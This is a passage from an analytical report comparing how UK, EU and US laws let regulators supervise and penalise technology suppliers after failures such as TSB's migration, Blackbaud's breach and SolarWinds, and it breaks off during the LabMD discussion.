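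About two weeks before the move, SABIS also wrote to TSB that it was confident the platform was ready. The letter referred to confirmations that SABIS had received, or expected to receive, from its subcontractors. The PRA considered these assurances partly statements of good intentions and expectations, and some came with caveats. TSB relied on them without checking whether SABIS had examined them critically. TSB had known in February that SABIS's system for managing subcontractors was unfinished and did not comply with TSB's outsourcing policy.

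The regulators fined TSB for managing its supplier, SABIS, badly, but did not fine SABIS itself. *Following a joint investigation the PRA and FCA have fined TSB Bank*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls this approach a "tried and tested formulation". It says that SABIS was partly to blame, but that the regulators had no enforcement powers over it.

They could also reach the bank's managers. The PRA later fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled. According to the Bank of England, he had not adequately considered whether to investigate further before assuring TSB's board that the supplier was ready. According to the PRA's notice, he had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB in 2015. If he had still held that job in April 2018, the PRA would have had no obvious way to fine him for the same over-optimism.

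Fining TSB was reasonable because TSB chose the timetable, accepted the weaker test, and could have refused to move until SABIS produced better evidence. Sabadell owned both companies, so its shareholders probably bore much of the cost anyway. An unrelated supplier would have lost money from a fine on its customer only if the customer could recover the money from it or took its business elsewhere.

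### Supply-chain duties that bind only the utility

American grid regulators have tried to improve suppliers' security without regulating suppliers. In 2016 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, ordered a new standard on supply chains. FERC said the standard should not place obligations directly on suppliers, because section 215 gave FERC no power over them. The standard, CIP-013, took effect in October 2020.

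Under CIP-013, a utility must have a written plan for managing the security risks of the products and services it buys for its more important control systems. The plan must cover how the utility will:

- learn of security incidents at the supplier, and coordinate the response
- learn of known flaws in the supplier's products
- find out when a supplier's employee should lose access to its systems
- check that software and updates are genuine
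- control the supplier's remote access

The utility must follow the plan when it buys, and a senior manager must approve it at least every 15 months.

But the standard expressly excludes the actual contract terms and the supplier's performance of them. A utility could ask its supplier for prompt warning of every flaw, be refused, and still comply if it had followed its process. NERC had little choice, since it would be harsh to punish a utility for a supplier's refusal when only two or three companies make the equipment. The standard works best for a large utility that can switch suppliers, while a small one may end up with the same supplier even if its plan is good.

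### The US Bank Service Company Act

American banking regulators have had more direct powers over suppliers since 1962, when Congress passed the Bank Service Company Act. If a federally supervised bank hires another company for services such as bookkeeping or data processing, its regulator may regulate and examine that work as though the bank were doing it on its own premises. The supplier doesn't need to be designated, because its contract with the bank brings the work within the Act. The bank must tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days.

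In practice, the federal agencies concentrate on suppliers that serve many banks and examine the largest jointly. They rate each supplier they examine and may send their reports to the banks that use it, but they don't publish the reports. Since 2022, a separate rule has required suppliers to tell affected banks as soon as possible about an incident that has disrupted, or is reasonably likely to disrupt, covered services for four hours or more. Banks have 36 hours to tell their regulators about the most serious incidents.

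The Act has no scale of fines for ordinary suppliers, so the agencies rely on general banking law. The top tier of penalties under that law, for knowing violations, was about $2.5 million a day in 2025. To penalise an independent contractor, an agency generally has to show that the contractor acted knowingly or recklessly. That is harder to prove than the negligence the ICO found at Advanced and Capita.

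The agencies have nevertheless obtained a large payment from a supplier. In January 2017, three of them announced that ServiceLink would pay $65 million because its predecessor had improperly prepared foreclosure documents for banks. The case concerned paperwork, so it is a precedent for penalising suppliers but not for penalising poor security.

### NIS2 and automatic coverage

The EU's NIS2 Directive covers suppliers based on their industry and size. A cloud host, data centre or managed IT provider generally comes within it if it has at least 50 employees or exceeds €10 million in both turnover and balance sheet. The directive applies to these companies automatically, without an authority selecting them, but they must register. Member states can add smaller companies in special cases, such as when a company is the only provider of an essential service.

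The directive requires security measures proportionate to the risk, much as Article 32 does, but in more detail. It lists supply-chain security, backups, the handling of software flaws and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication. For cloud hosts, data centres and managed IT providers, the European Commission added a technical regulation in October 2024 with requirements such as logging and network separation. Several of these controls were missing at Advanced or Capita. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be held liable for failures.

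Authorities have much stronger powers over "essential" companies than over "important" ones. Essential companies include most large suppliers in these industries, while important ones are mostly medium-sized. Authorities can inspect an essential company at any time, order audits and scan its systems for flaws. If it ignores their orders, they can ask for its chief executive to be temporarily suspended from management. They investigate an important company only once they have evidence that it may be breaking the rules. A medium-sized IT provider to hospitals may therefore have its first inspection only after its first breach, as it would under the GDPR.

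Member states must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential companies, and at least €7 million or 1.4% for important ones, whichever is higher in each case. If a data protection regulator has already fined a company under the GDPR, the cybersecurity authority can't fine it again for the same conduct, but it can still issue orders.

NIS2 takes effect through national laws, and many countries were late to pass them. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline, the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 member states for not fully adopting it. Suppliers have therefore been subject to enforcement for very different lengths of time depending on where they are based, and a lack of well-known fines so far is weak evidence of how strict the authorities will be.

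### DORA and its daily penalties

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers fewer suppliers than NIS2 but subjects them to closer supervision. Every bank and insurer it covers must manage its technology suppliers. The three EU financial authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, also jointly name the suppliers the sector depends on most. They consider how many important firms use a supplier and for which functions, how easily those firms could replace it, and how a large failure would affect financial services. A supplier has six weeks to respond before the authorities decide whether to name it, and may also volunteer to be named.

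The first list, published in November 2025, has 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Bloomberg, SAP, IBM and Tata Consultancy Services. A company based outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation if it wants to keep its financial customers there. This is a simpler way to reach suppliers outside the EU than the CNIL's monitoring argument in the Mobius case.

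One of the three authorities leads the supervision of each supplier. It can demand documents, investigate, inspect premises and recommend changes. The supplier then has 60 days to say that it will follow the recommendations or explain why it won't. If it refuses, national authorities can, as a last resort, require banks to suspend or end their use of the service.

DORA's penalties are smaller than they first appear. The lead authority can charge a supplier up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for every day of non-compliance, for up to six months. Because the percentage applies to daily turnover, six months at the full rate come to only about 0.5% of annual turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €1 billion, that is about €27,000 a day and €5 million in total.

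The daily penalty also applies only when a supplier withholds information, obstructs an investigation or fails to report what it has done about recommendations. It does not apply to poor security or to rejecting a recommendation. A supplier that answered every question promptly could therefore admit that its patching was poor and decline to improve it without owing a penalty, although its customers might be ordered to stop using its services.

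DORA would not have brought SABIS under direct supervision, because it excludes suppliers that serve only their own corporate group. The exclusion makes sense for a law about shared dependence, since a failure at a group's own IT company is unlikely to disrupt several unrelated banks at once. But it leaves regulators to address a failure like TSB's through the bank rather than the supplier.

### The UK critical third parties regime

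The UK took years to introduce its equivalent. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had monitored the risk from cloud providers since 2018. By 2021 it had concluded that reliance on a few suppliers could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly, according to HM Treasury (2024). Parliament passed the necessary law in 2023. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that the detailed rules took effect in January 2025 but applied to no supplier until the Treasury designated one.

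The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The process usually begins with a regulator's recommendation and takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*. The Treasury makes each designation through regulations under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, as Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) explains.

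The first four critical third party designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered companies belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reported in November that the total had reached nine. Parliament's Treasury Committee has urged the government to designate AI companies too, according to Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026).

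The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA supervise these companies jointly, but only for the critical services they provide to the financial sector. A designated company must manage risks in its own supply chain, test how it would cope with severe disruption, and report serious incidents to the regulators and the affected financial firms. The regulators can gather information, and make and enforce rules for these companies, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

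However, the regulators can't fine these suppliers. They can publish a criticism of the supplier, attach conditions to its services or, at worst, forbid it to serve financial firms. If a British bank mismanages its cloud host, the regulators can therefore fine the bank tens of millions of pounds, but they can only criticise or restrict the host. The ICO could still fine the host if personal data were involved.

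### The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

UK regulations from 2018 cover operators in health, energy, transport and water, along with a few digital services, including cloud computing. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would add medium and large managed IT providers, supervised by the Information Commission, and data centres above certain thresholds, supervised by Ofcom. Like NIS2, it would cover these companies automatically.

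It would also let regulators designate individual "critical suppliers" that meet a quite demanding test. According to the UK government's *Designating critical suppliers*, the company must supply a regulated organisation directly and depend on IT to do so. An incident must be able to disrupt essential or digital services, and the disruption must be likely to significantly affect the economy or daily life. The regulator must also consider whether customers could buy the service elsewhere and whether other laws already deal with the risk. A designated company could appeal to the First-tier Tribunal.

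The government's main example is Synnovis, which runs pathology laboratories for the NHS. A cyberattack in June 2024 disrupted more than 11,000 appointments and operations in London, and the UK government's *Summary of the Bill* says the attack contributed to a patient's death. Synnovis put its losses at £32.7 million. The test refers to goods and services in general because a laboratory supplier like Synnovis can be as hard to replace as a software company. The bill could probably also have covered Advanced, whose products the NHS depended on.

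Managed IT providers, data centres and digital services would have to report serious incidents to their regulator, then identify customers likely to have been harmed and keep them informed, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). They would also have to report significant breaches that had not yet interrupted a service, so the duty would cover some intrusions that an outage-based rule misses.

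The maximum fine is now £17 million, which the UK government's *Enforcement* (2025) acknowledges can be less than the cost of complying for many large companies. The bill would raise the maximum for serious breaches to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and set it at £10 million or 2% for other breaches. Lewis Silkin's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill introduced* (2025) adds that continuing breaches could bring fines of £50,000 a day and that the maximums are higher than the EU's.

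The UK government intends to limit the turnover used to calculate maximum fines to an amount proportionate to the regulated services that a company provides in the UK. The turnover of other companies in the group might also count, for example if the parent influenced the decision that led to the breach. Under the GDPR, the ICO used the whole Capita group's turnover as a matter of course. A global cloud company with modest British sales could therefore face a maximum fine much smaller than 4% of its worldwide turnover.

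The bill was still not law in early December 2026. The Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter reported that the Lords would consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. The government had also added powers concerning AI security incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Even after the bill passes, the duties on suppliers will need further regulations, which the government plans to consult on first, so no regulator is likely to fine a critical supplier under the bill for some time.

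### What each law could cost a supplier

The table applies the maximum penalties to a supplier with an annual turnover of one billion, in dollars, euros or pounds as appropriate.

| Law | How a supplier comes under it | Highest penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Service Company Act | Contract with a federally supervised bank | About $2.5 million a day, for knowing violations | In force since 1962 |
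| NIS2 | Industry and size | €20 million, or more if national law allows | In force through national laws, many of them late |
| DORA | Selection by EU financial authorities | About €27,000 a day, or €5 million over six months | In force; 19 companies on the first list |
| UK critical third parties regime | Designation by the Treasury | No fine, but a possible ban on serving financial firms | In force; nine companies designated |
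| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Industry and size, or designation by a regulator | £40 million, if all turnover counts | Not yet law |

No supplier appears to have received a published penalty for weak security under the European or British laws in the table. The UK financial regulators have supervised their first four companies for less than five months, and DORA's supervision of named suppliers is about a year old. For now, a European supplier that neglects its security has more reason to fear a GDPR fine than a penalty under these laws, if it handles personal data. The threat of a GDPR fine is much weaker for a supplier whose systems only run pumps or carry payment messages and hold little personal data.

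### Inspection compared with punishment

An inspector can look at suppliers that nobody has attacked yet, and so can't reason from hindsight. If an inspector had asked Advanced's health and care division for its scanning reports in June 2022, the gaps would have been obvious, and the inspector could have ordered more scans before the attack in August.

Inspection can also deal with near misses. A fine for installing a patch a few days late would seem excessive, but an inspector can tell the company to be quicker.

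But supervisors see only part of what a firm does. The PRA was already supervising TSB when the bank planned its move, and had warned it at the start that a failure could be especially damaging for such a young brand. The plans were extensive, and the final readiness memo ran to 972 pages. The decision to test one data centre instead of two was informal and undocumented, so a supervisor reading the file would probably have missed it. Supervising SABIS might have helped, since SABIS proposed testing only one, but only if the supervisor had asked about that test at the right time.

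Other companies also learn less from inspections than from published fines. The ICO's penalty notices on Advanced and Capita let any supplier compare its own handling of passwords, patches and alerts with theirs. American bank examiners send their reports only to the supplier and its banks, and most of the EU authorities' findings under DORA will stay private. There is good reason for this, since publishing a cloud host's weaknesses would help attackers, but it gives suppliers outside the scheme little idea of what an inspector would want from them. Regulators could solve most of this problem at little risk by publishing common findings without naming companies.

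The UK's financial regulators are asking for views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). The UK government puts the cost of the cybersecurity bill at less than £150 million a year, compared with the estimated £14.7 billion that cyberattacks cost British businesses. On those figures, the bill would pay for itself by preventing about 1% of the losses. This is harder than that figure suggests because the bill covers only a small part of the economy, though failures in that part do the most damage to everyone else.

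A House of Lords committee doubts that the bill goes far enough. Martin (2026) reports in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the committee called in November for wider regulation and for regulators with enough resources to enforce the rules. A regulator with the power to inspect thousands of suppliers would leave most of them unchecked if it had only enough staff to visit a few dozen.

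The two methods work better together. An inspector's advice carries more weight if ignoring it can lead to a fine, which DORA does not provide for. Inspection records would also make negligence easier to prove after a breach, because a supplier that had received a clear written warning couldn't easily plead ignorance. The danger is that an authority that inspected a supplier and found nothing wrong may be reluctant to call its security negligent a few months later, because people would question the inspection.

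### Suppliers too important to punish

The suppliers that most need supervision are also the hardest to punish. If the UK regulators banned one of the large cloud companies from serving banks, the banks would have to move their systems in a hurry. TSB's experience suggests this could go badly, since it ran into trouble with a single move after more than two years of preparation. An outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 interrupted services at several British banks for hours. A sudden ban could therefore do more harm than the weakness that provoked it, and both the regulator and the supplier know this.

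This is a strong objection to relying on bans and suspensions, as the British regime for finance does once criticism has failed. It is much weaker against fines, because a company can pay a fine and keep its servers running. The regulators have intermediate options, such as stopping a supplier from taking on new financial customers while leaving existing ones alone, or attaching conditions to a particular service. Public criticism might also matter to a company that sells largely on its reputation for reliability. But a power to fine would be more credible than any of these, and Parliament should have included one in the financial regime, as it is about to do for other critical suppliers.

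Large companies may also treat fines as a cost of doing business. A maximum fine linked to turnover helps prevent this, unless turnover is defined so narrowly that the maximum is too low.

### Customers who relax

Banks may check a supplier less carefully once they know that the Bank of England is watching it. TSB was reassured by a letter from SABIS, and an official designation looks far more reassuring. Designation shows only that a supplier is important, not that it is secure. The British rules therefore forbid a designated company from suggesting that the regulators have approved or endorsed it. The UK government also stresses that financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers, as they do under DORA.

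Banks could relax some of their own checks without harm, because a supervisor can inspect a cloud host's data centres once, and do it better than hundreds of banks could separately. But the supervisor can't check whether a particular bank has set up its cloud accounts properly, has a tested way to keep operating during an outage, or has agreed to skip half of a test. Fining a bank that left those checks to the supervisor would still be justified.

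The American system comes closest to a sensible division of work, because banks can read the examiners' report on a supplier they use. The report gives them findings from an inspection they could not have carried out themselves, and they can't later claim that nobody told them about the problems it describes. European and British authorities could likewise share more of their findings with suppliers' customers.

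## How United States regulators reach suppliers

American bank examiners can inspect a technology supplier only for the work it does for banks. Most other suppliers have no equivalent supervisor, and the United States has no general data protection law like the GDPR. Several authorities therefore act against suppliers under laws that protect consumers, investors, patients or public funds.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what publicly traded companies tell investors. State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, enforce state laws on consumer protection and breach notification. Since 2009, they have also been able to enforce the federal health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA).

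### One breach at Blackbaud, four settlements

Blackbaud sells software that charities, schools and hospitals use to raise money and keep records on donors, students and patients. It has over 45,000 customers, according to the Federal Register's *Blackbaud, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). Between February and May 2020 an attacker copied data from thousands of these customers. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Blackbaud paid the attacker a ransom to delete the data.

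Blackbaud announced the breach on 16 July 2020 and said the attacker had not obtained donors' bank account details or Social Security numbers. Its staff learned within days that this was wrong, and the company later entered into four settlements.

| Authority | Date | Main complaint | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | March 2023 | Misleading investors | $3 million |
| 49 states and the District of Columbia | October 2023 | Weak security and poor notice to customers | $49.5 million |
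| FTC | May 2024 | Weak security, inaccurate notice and keeping unneeded data | None |
| California | June 2024 | Weak security and misleading statements | $6.75 million |

The SEC (2023) penalised Blackbaud for its disclosures about a breach, not for its security. It found that staff who learned of the theft of bank details did not tell the senior managers responsible for public statements, because the company lacked proper procedures for passing on such information. In August 2020 Blackbaud filed a quarterly report that omitted the theft and described the risk of one as hypothetical. The company neither admitted nor denied the findings. A supplier without publicly traded shares or bonds usually files no such reports, so the SEC would have much less basis for penalising it.

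According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces $49.5 Million Multistate Settlement with Blackbaud* (2023), the states alleged that Blackbaud had left known security gaps open, and that its late and incomplete information about the breach may have confused customers about whether to notify their own donors or patients. Blackbaud agreed to encrypt its databases, watch the dark web for stolen data, report incidents to its board and help customers with their notifications. An outside assessor must check its compliance for seven years.

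The FTC's complaint had five counts. Two alleged that Blackbaud had deceptively overstated its security before the breach and understated the theft afterwards. The other three alleged unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. This test suits cases against suppliers quite well. A donor to a charity doesn't choose the charity's software and may never have heard of Blackbaud, so can hardly avoid the risk. The FTC also alleged that Blackbaud could have fixed each security failing with readily available measures at relatively low cost, so it is hard to see any benefit in leaving them out.

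One of the unfairness counts was about Blackbaud keeping customers' backup files indefinitely, including those of former customers. As a result, the attacker got data that Blackbaud no longer needed and should have deleted. The FTC had no rule like the one the CNIL applied to Mobius, so it treated the retention as an unfair practice. Three commissioners called this count, and another on the inaccurate breach notice, a "new step forward". Blackbaud settled, so no court examined either count.

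California settled with Blackbaud separately from the other states. *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6.75 Million Settlement Against Blackbaud* (2024) describes violations of the state's laws on data security, unfair competition and false advertising. The main failings were familiar, including a lack of multi-factor authentication and poor monitoring. The settlement required Blackbaud to keep as few backup files containing personal data as possible and to dispose of them securely.

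Blackbaud's payments came to $59.25 million, more than 5% of its 2023 revenue of about $1.1 billion. Advanced and Capita each paid less than 1% of group turnover. Article 83(3) of the GDPR limited the combined total of Capita's two fines, but no American rule did the same for Blackbaud. Still, the states do not seem to have charged Blackbaud twice for the same people. California's settlement and the one with the other 49 states and the District of Columbia each work out at about 17 cents per resident. Much of the duplication was in Blackbaud's workload, since it had to negotiate four settlements over four years and now has to follow overlapping security requirements.

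### Illuminate Education and ten million students

The FTC's powers over suppliers and customers are almost the reverse of those of the regulators that fined TSB. The FTC Act exempts banks, largely excludes charities and generally does not cover public school districts, but it does cover the companies that sell them software.

Illuminate Education sold schools software for tracking students' progress. In December 2021 a hacker entered its databases with the login details of an employee who had left three and a half years earlier. The databases held information on 10.1 million students, including some health information. The FTC alleged that a contractor had warned Illuminate about security weaknesses as early as January 2020, and that the company stored student data in plain text until at least January 2022. It also alleged that Illuminate took nearly two years to notify some school districts,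 which together had more than 380,000 students.

In November 2025 Illuminate agreed to pay California, New York and Connecticut a total of $5.1 million. The following month the FTC announced a proposed order that included no payment but would require Illuminate to run a security programme, delete data it doesn't need and publish a schedule for deleting the rest. These terms closely resemble Blackbaud's, even though the FTC had changed from Democratic to Republican leadership in between. Suppliers should therefore probably not expect the FTC to lose interest in old data when the government changes.

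Illuminate could have closed the forgotten account in its systems on the day the employee left, but a school could have done little about it.

### Health suppliers and the duty to analyse risk

HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces HIPAA against healthcare providers and insurers, and against their business associates, which have been directly liable since 2013. Its recent cases against these suppliers rely heavily on the Security Rule's requirement for an "accurate and thorough" assessment of the risks to electronic patient data.

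HHS's *Resolution Agreement* with MMG Fusion, a company that sells marketing and management software to dentists, requires MMG to list every building, device, system and application that creates, stores, sends or receives patient data. MMG must then assess the risks in each to the data's confidentiality, integrity and availability, and write a plan for reducing them.

Investigators can easily prove that a risk analysis is missing, because the supplier either has a document from before the attack or doesn't. Its absence was a violation whether or not anyone attacked, so the finding depends little on hindsight. But a risk analysis doesn't by itself stop a break-in. A supplier could write an excellent one and still leave a server unpatched, although the Security Rule also requires it to reduce the risks it has found.

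The payments are mostly modest. The case titles in HHS's *Resolution Agreements*, a list of cases up to August 2025, name business associates that paid between $75,000 and $2.3 million. The largest of these payments, in 2020, concerned a breach affecting more than 6 million people. HIPAA penalties do not depend on turnover. In 2024 the maximum was about $2.1 million a year for repeated violations of the same provision, though a case can involve several provisions and years.

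Three settlements announced in 2025 and 2026 show how little the number of victims determines the payment:

- BST, an accounting firm that received patient data from a client, paid $175,000 after ransomware infected its network in December 2019, according to HHS (2025).
- MMG paid $10,000 over a breach affecting about 15 million people. HHS (2026) took its financial condition into account.
- Consociate, which administers employers' health plans, paid $225,000 over a breach affecting about 136,500 people.

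HHS announced Consociate's settlement in April 2026 together with three others, all with organisations that hire suppliers rather than with suppliers. One of these, a company's health plan, paid $245,000, more than Consociate, although only 9,316 people were affected. These settlements give no sign that HHS treats suppliers more harshly than their customers.

MMG's case also concerned its failure to tell customers about a breach. A business associate must notify affected customers without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering a breach, a more definite deadline than the GDPR's "without undue delay". An intruder entered MMG's system in December 2020, and patients' names, contact details and appointment times ended up on the dark web. HHS learned of this from a complaint in January 2023 and found that MMG had not notified the dentists. The settlement, signed in June 2025, four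 and a half years after the attack, gave MMG 30 days to produce a list of affected customers. By then, many patients had probably changed dentist and some of the dentists had probably retired.

Such delays are common. BST settled more than five and a half years after its ransomware attack, and HHS has only six years from a violation to impose a penalty. In August, Fisher (2026) observed in *Record Access Remains an Issue* that settlements had slowed significantly over the previous year and a half.

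HHS can impose a penalty on a company that refuses to settle, but it may then have to defend the penalty in court. In 2018 a judge upheld its $4.3 million penalty on M.D. Anderson, a Texas cancer centre that had lost unencrypted devices containing patient data. A federal appeals court cancelled the penalty in 2021. HHS's rule required the centre to have "a mechanism" for encrypting data, and the centre had one, though its staff did not always use it. The court held that this wording did not require the centre to encrypt everything. A supplier that can afford lawyers can make a similar argument whenever HHS demands more than the text of its rules requires.

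### When the states act against health suppliers

State attorneys general have recently been active in health care too. Perry Johnson & Associates, which transcribes doctors' dictated notes, did not require multi-factor authentication for remote access to its systems. In 2023 hackers got in with an employee's login and took files on 13.3 million people. According to *Company that failed to protect medical data agrees to $300,000 penalty* (Ledda, 2026), the company's software recorded the intrusion, but nobody had set it up to alert the security team. The company found out two months later, when the hackers contacted it.

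In November 2026 Perry Johnson agreed to pay four states $300,000 and reform its security, and it will owe another $9.7 million if it fails to carry out the reforms (Smalley, 2026, *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack*). The immediate payment comes to about two cents per victim. The suspended amount is 32 times as large, which gives the company a strong reason to spend money on security rather than on the penalty. The suspended penalty only works if the states check the reforms and would collect the money, which could be difficult if the company couldn't afford to pay in full at the start.

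In October 2026, New York and Connecticut settled with both Boston Children's Health Physicians, a network of children's doctors, and its security supplier, XTIUM, over a 2024 breach. The network and XTIUM will pay New York $2.1 million and Connecticut $540,000, according to *Pediatric health network, vendor to pay New York $2.1 million* (2026).

The customer may also be the only company able to pay. In 2019 hackers broke into a debt collector that worked for several medical laboratories. The collector filed for bankruptcy soon afterwards, and in 2021 the states suspended a $21 million payment because the company couldn't afford it. Seven years after the breach, Labcorp, one of the collector's customers, has settled with 44 attorneys general and will pay $2.3 million, as Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Announces Settlement with Labcorp over Data Breach* (2026) reports.

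### ACI Worldwide's test with real accounts

ACI Worldwide processes payments for other companies, including a large mortgage company then known to borrowers as Mr. Cooper. In April 2021, its staff were testing a payment system with real borrowers' data instead of invented data. The test instructions went into the live banking network by mistake, with no intruder involved, and ACI tried to take about $2.3 billion in mortgage payments from the accounts of nearly 500,000 homeowners. Some found their accounts overdrawn.

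The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces federal consumer finance law, ordered ACI to pay $25 million in June 2023. State authorities obtained another $20 million. The bureau can act against suppliers because the law that created it covers companies that provide services to consumer lenders, as well as the lenders. The bureau alleged that ACI had acted unfairly and had started electronic transfers without the account holders' permission, so the case did not depend on how well ACI protected its systems from hackers.

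The bureau's order also prohibits ACI from using consumers' sensitive financial data for testing unless it documents a compelling business reason and gets their consent. ACI's test caused trouble within hours, whereas the damage from Mobius's copy of Deezer's data came years later.

ACI is perhaps the best American precedent for penalising a supplier whose product malfunctions, but it is a somewhat special case because consumer finance law has strict rules on taking money from people's accounts. Regulators would need a different law to penalise a supplier whose software gave a doctor the wrong test result. The bureau dropped many of its pending cases in 2025, so a supplier that made ACI's mistake today might be more at risk of penalties from the states than from the bureau.

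### Illumina and false claims about security

The False Claims Act dates from the Civil War, when Congress wanted to punish suppliers that cheated the Union army. The Act makes a company liable for knowingly submitting a false claim for payment to the federal government. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The falsehood must also matter to the government's decision to pay.

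Illumina sold federal agencies machines that read DNA and the software to run them. The Justice Department alleged that between 2016 and 2023 the company lacked an adequate programme for finding and fixing security flaws in that software, and that it falsely claimed to follow standards from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization. In July 2025 Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million without admitting liability.

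The department argued that the claims were false whether or not a breach had occurred, because the agencies had paid for secure products and received less secure ones. It did not allege that anyone had broken into a machine. In April 2023, federal agencies had warned laboratories of a flaw in Illumina's software that could let an attacker take control of an instrument remotely.

A former Illumina manager started the case by suing on the government's behalf, and received $1.9 million of the settlement. Employees can know about weak security years before any attack, and the False Claims Act offers them a share of the money recovered if they report it. The government can therefore learn about weak security at suppliers that nobody has attacked yet.

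Other authorities could copy this only to a limited extent. The government must have paid for the product, directly or through a programme such as Medicare, so a supplier that sells only to private hospitals and makes no claims to the government is mostly beyond the Act's reach. The Act also punishes false statements rather than weak security. A supplier that disclosed its poor security would have committed no fraud, though it would presumably have sold fewer machines.

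### How the SEC's case against SolarWinds ended

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In 2020 it emerged that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in the software's updates, which up to 18,000 customers had installed. The SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It accused them of misleading investors about the company's security and failing to maintain the internal accounting controls that securities law requires.

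In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. The SEC had argued that accounting controls include protection against hackers, because software is one of a company's most valuable assets. The judge rejected this argument because the provision on accounting controls concerns financial accounting. If the SEC had won this argument, it could have judged the security of every listed supplier directly. The judge also dismissed the claims about how SolarWinds described the attack to investors after discovering it.

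The judge let the SEC continue with one part of its fraud claims, which concerned a statement on SolarWinds' website that the company used strong passwords and carefully controlled access. The SEC had internal messages suggesting that SolarWinds staff knew otherwise. But in November 2025 the SEC permanently dropped the whole case, with no payment from SolarWinds or Brown. The SEC said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

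In October 2024, four technology companies that were SolarWinds customers, including Unisys and Mimecast, agreed to pay a total of about $7 million for playing down the attack's effects on them.

Blackbaud's $3 million settlement came before the SolarWinds ruling, but the ruling does not clearly undermine it, because Blackbaud had told investors something its own staff knew to be false. In SolarWinds, the SEC had much less success when it tried to judge the security itself. A listed supplier can therefore worry less about the SEC's opinion of its security measures, but should still have its engineers check the security claims on its website.

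### What a consent order prescribes

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5. It can obtain a consent order and then seek penalties if the company breaks it, up to $53,088 per violation in 2025. In 2022 Twitter paid $150 million for breaking a 2011 order.

The FTC publishes a proposed order for comment before finalising it. The proposed order against Blackbaud received two comments, according to the FTC (2024). The final order lasts 20 years, with certain exceptions, and covers much more than fixing the security flaws the attacker used.

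Blackbaud must delete customers' backup files unless it is keeping them to provide its services. For the files it keeps, it must follow a written schedule that states why it is keeping the data and when it will delete them. It must also run a comprehensive security programme, which includes 14 requirements, according to HIPAA Journal. The company must not misrepresent its security or any future breach.

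Several other terms are meant to ensure that Blackbaud complies. An independent professional must assess its security programme at the start and then every two years, and Blackbaud must disclose all important facts to that assessor. Blackbaud's head of security must certify its compliance each year. The company must also tell the FTC whenever it reports a breach of personal data to another public authority.

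Complying with the order could easily cost a supplier more than a moderate fine, because it has to pay for around ten outside assessments as well as the security itself. The order also lets the FTC check the company's security for years without waiting for another breach, which the ICO's fine on Advanced did not allow the ICO to do. The weakness is that the supplier pays its own assessor. Since 2019 the FTC has required assessors to identify the evidence for their conclusions instead of relying mainly on what managers tell them, and has reserved the right to approve the choice of assessor.

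### LabMD and the vagueness objection

LabMD, a small Atlanta company, tested patients' samples for doctors. Its billing manager had installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music, on a work computer and accidentally used it to share a file with data on about 9,300 patients. In 2008 a security company called Tiversa found the file and tried to sell LabMD its services. When LabMD refused, Tiversa passed the information to the FTC.

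The FTC brought a case against LabMD in 2013, and the company fought it instead of settling. An administrative judge dismissed the complaint because the FTC had not shown that the exposure was likely to cause substantial injury. The commissioners overruled the judge in 2016 and ordered LabMD, which had largely stopped operating by then, to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect consumers' data.

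In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the federal appeals court in Atlanta struck down the FTC's order against LabMD. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice. But the order demanded a complete overhaul of the company's security without telling it to stop any specific practice and, in the court's words, said "precious little about how this is to be accomplished".

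The court illustrated the problem with a hypothetical dispute in which the FTC later accused LabMD of breaking the order by leaving out some security measure. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable programme includes the measure, and LabMD's expert would disagree. The order wouldn't mention the measure, so the judge could not find that LabMD had clearly disobeyed. If the judge sided with the FTC anyway, the court would in effect be rewriting the order, and might have to do so again for every new measure the FTC wanted.

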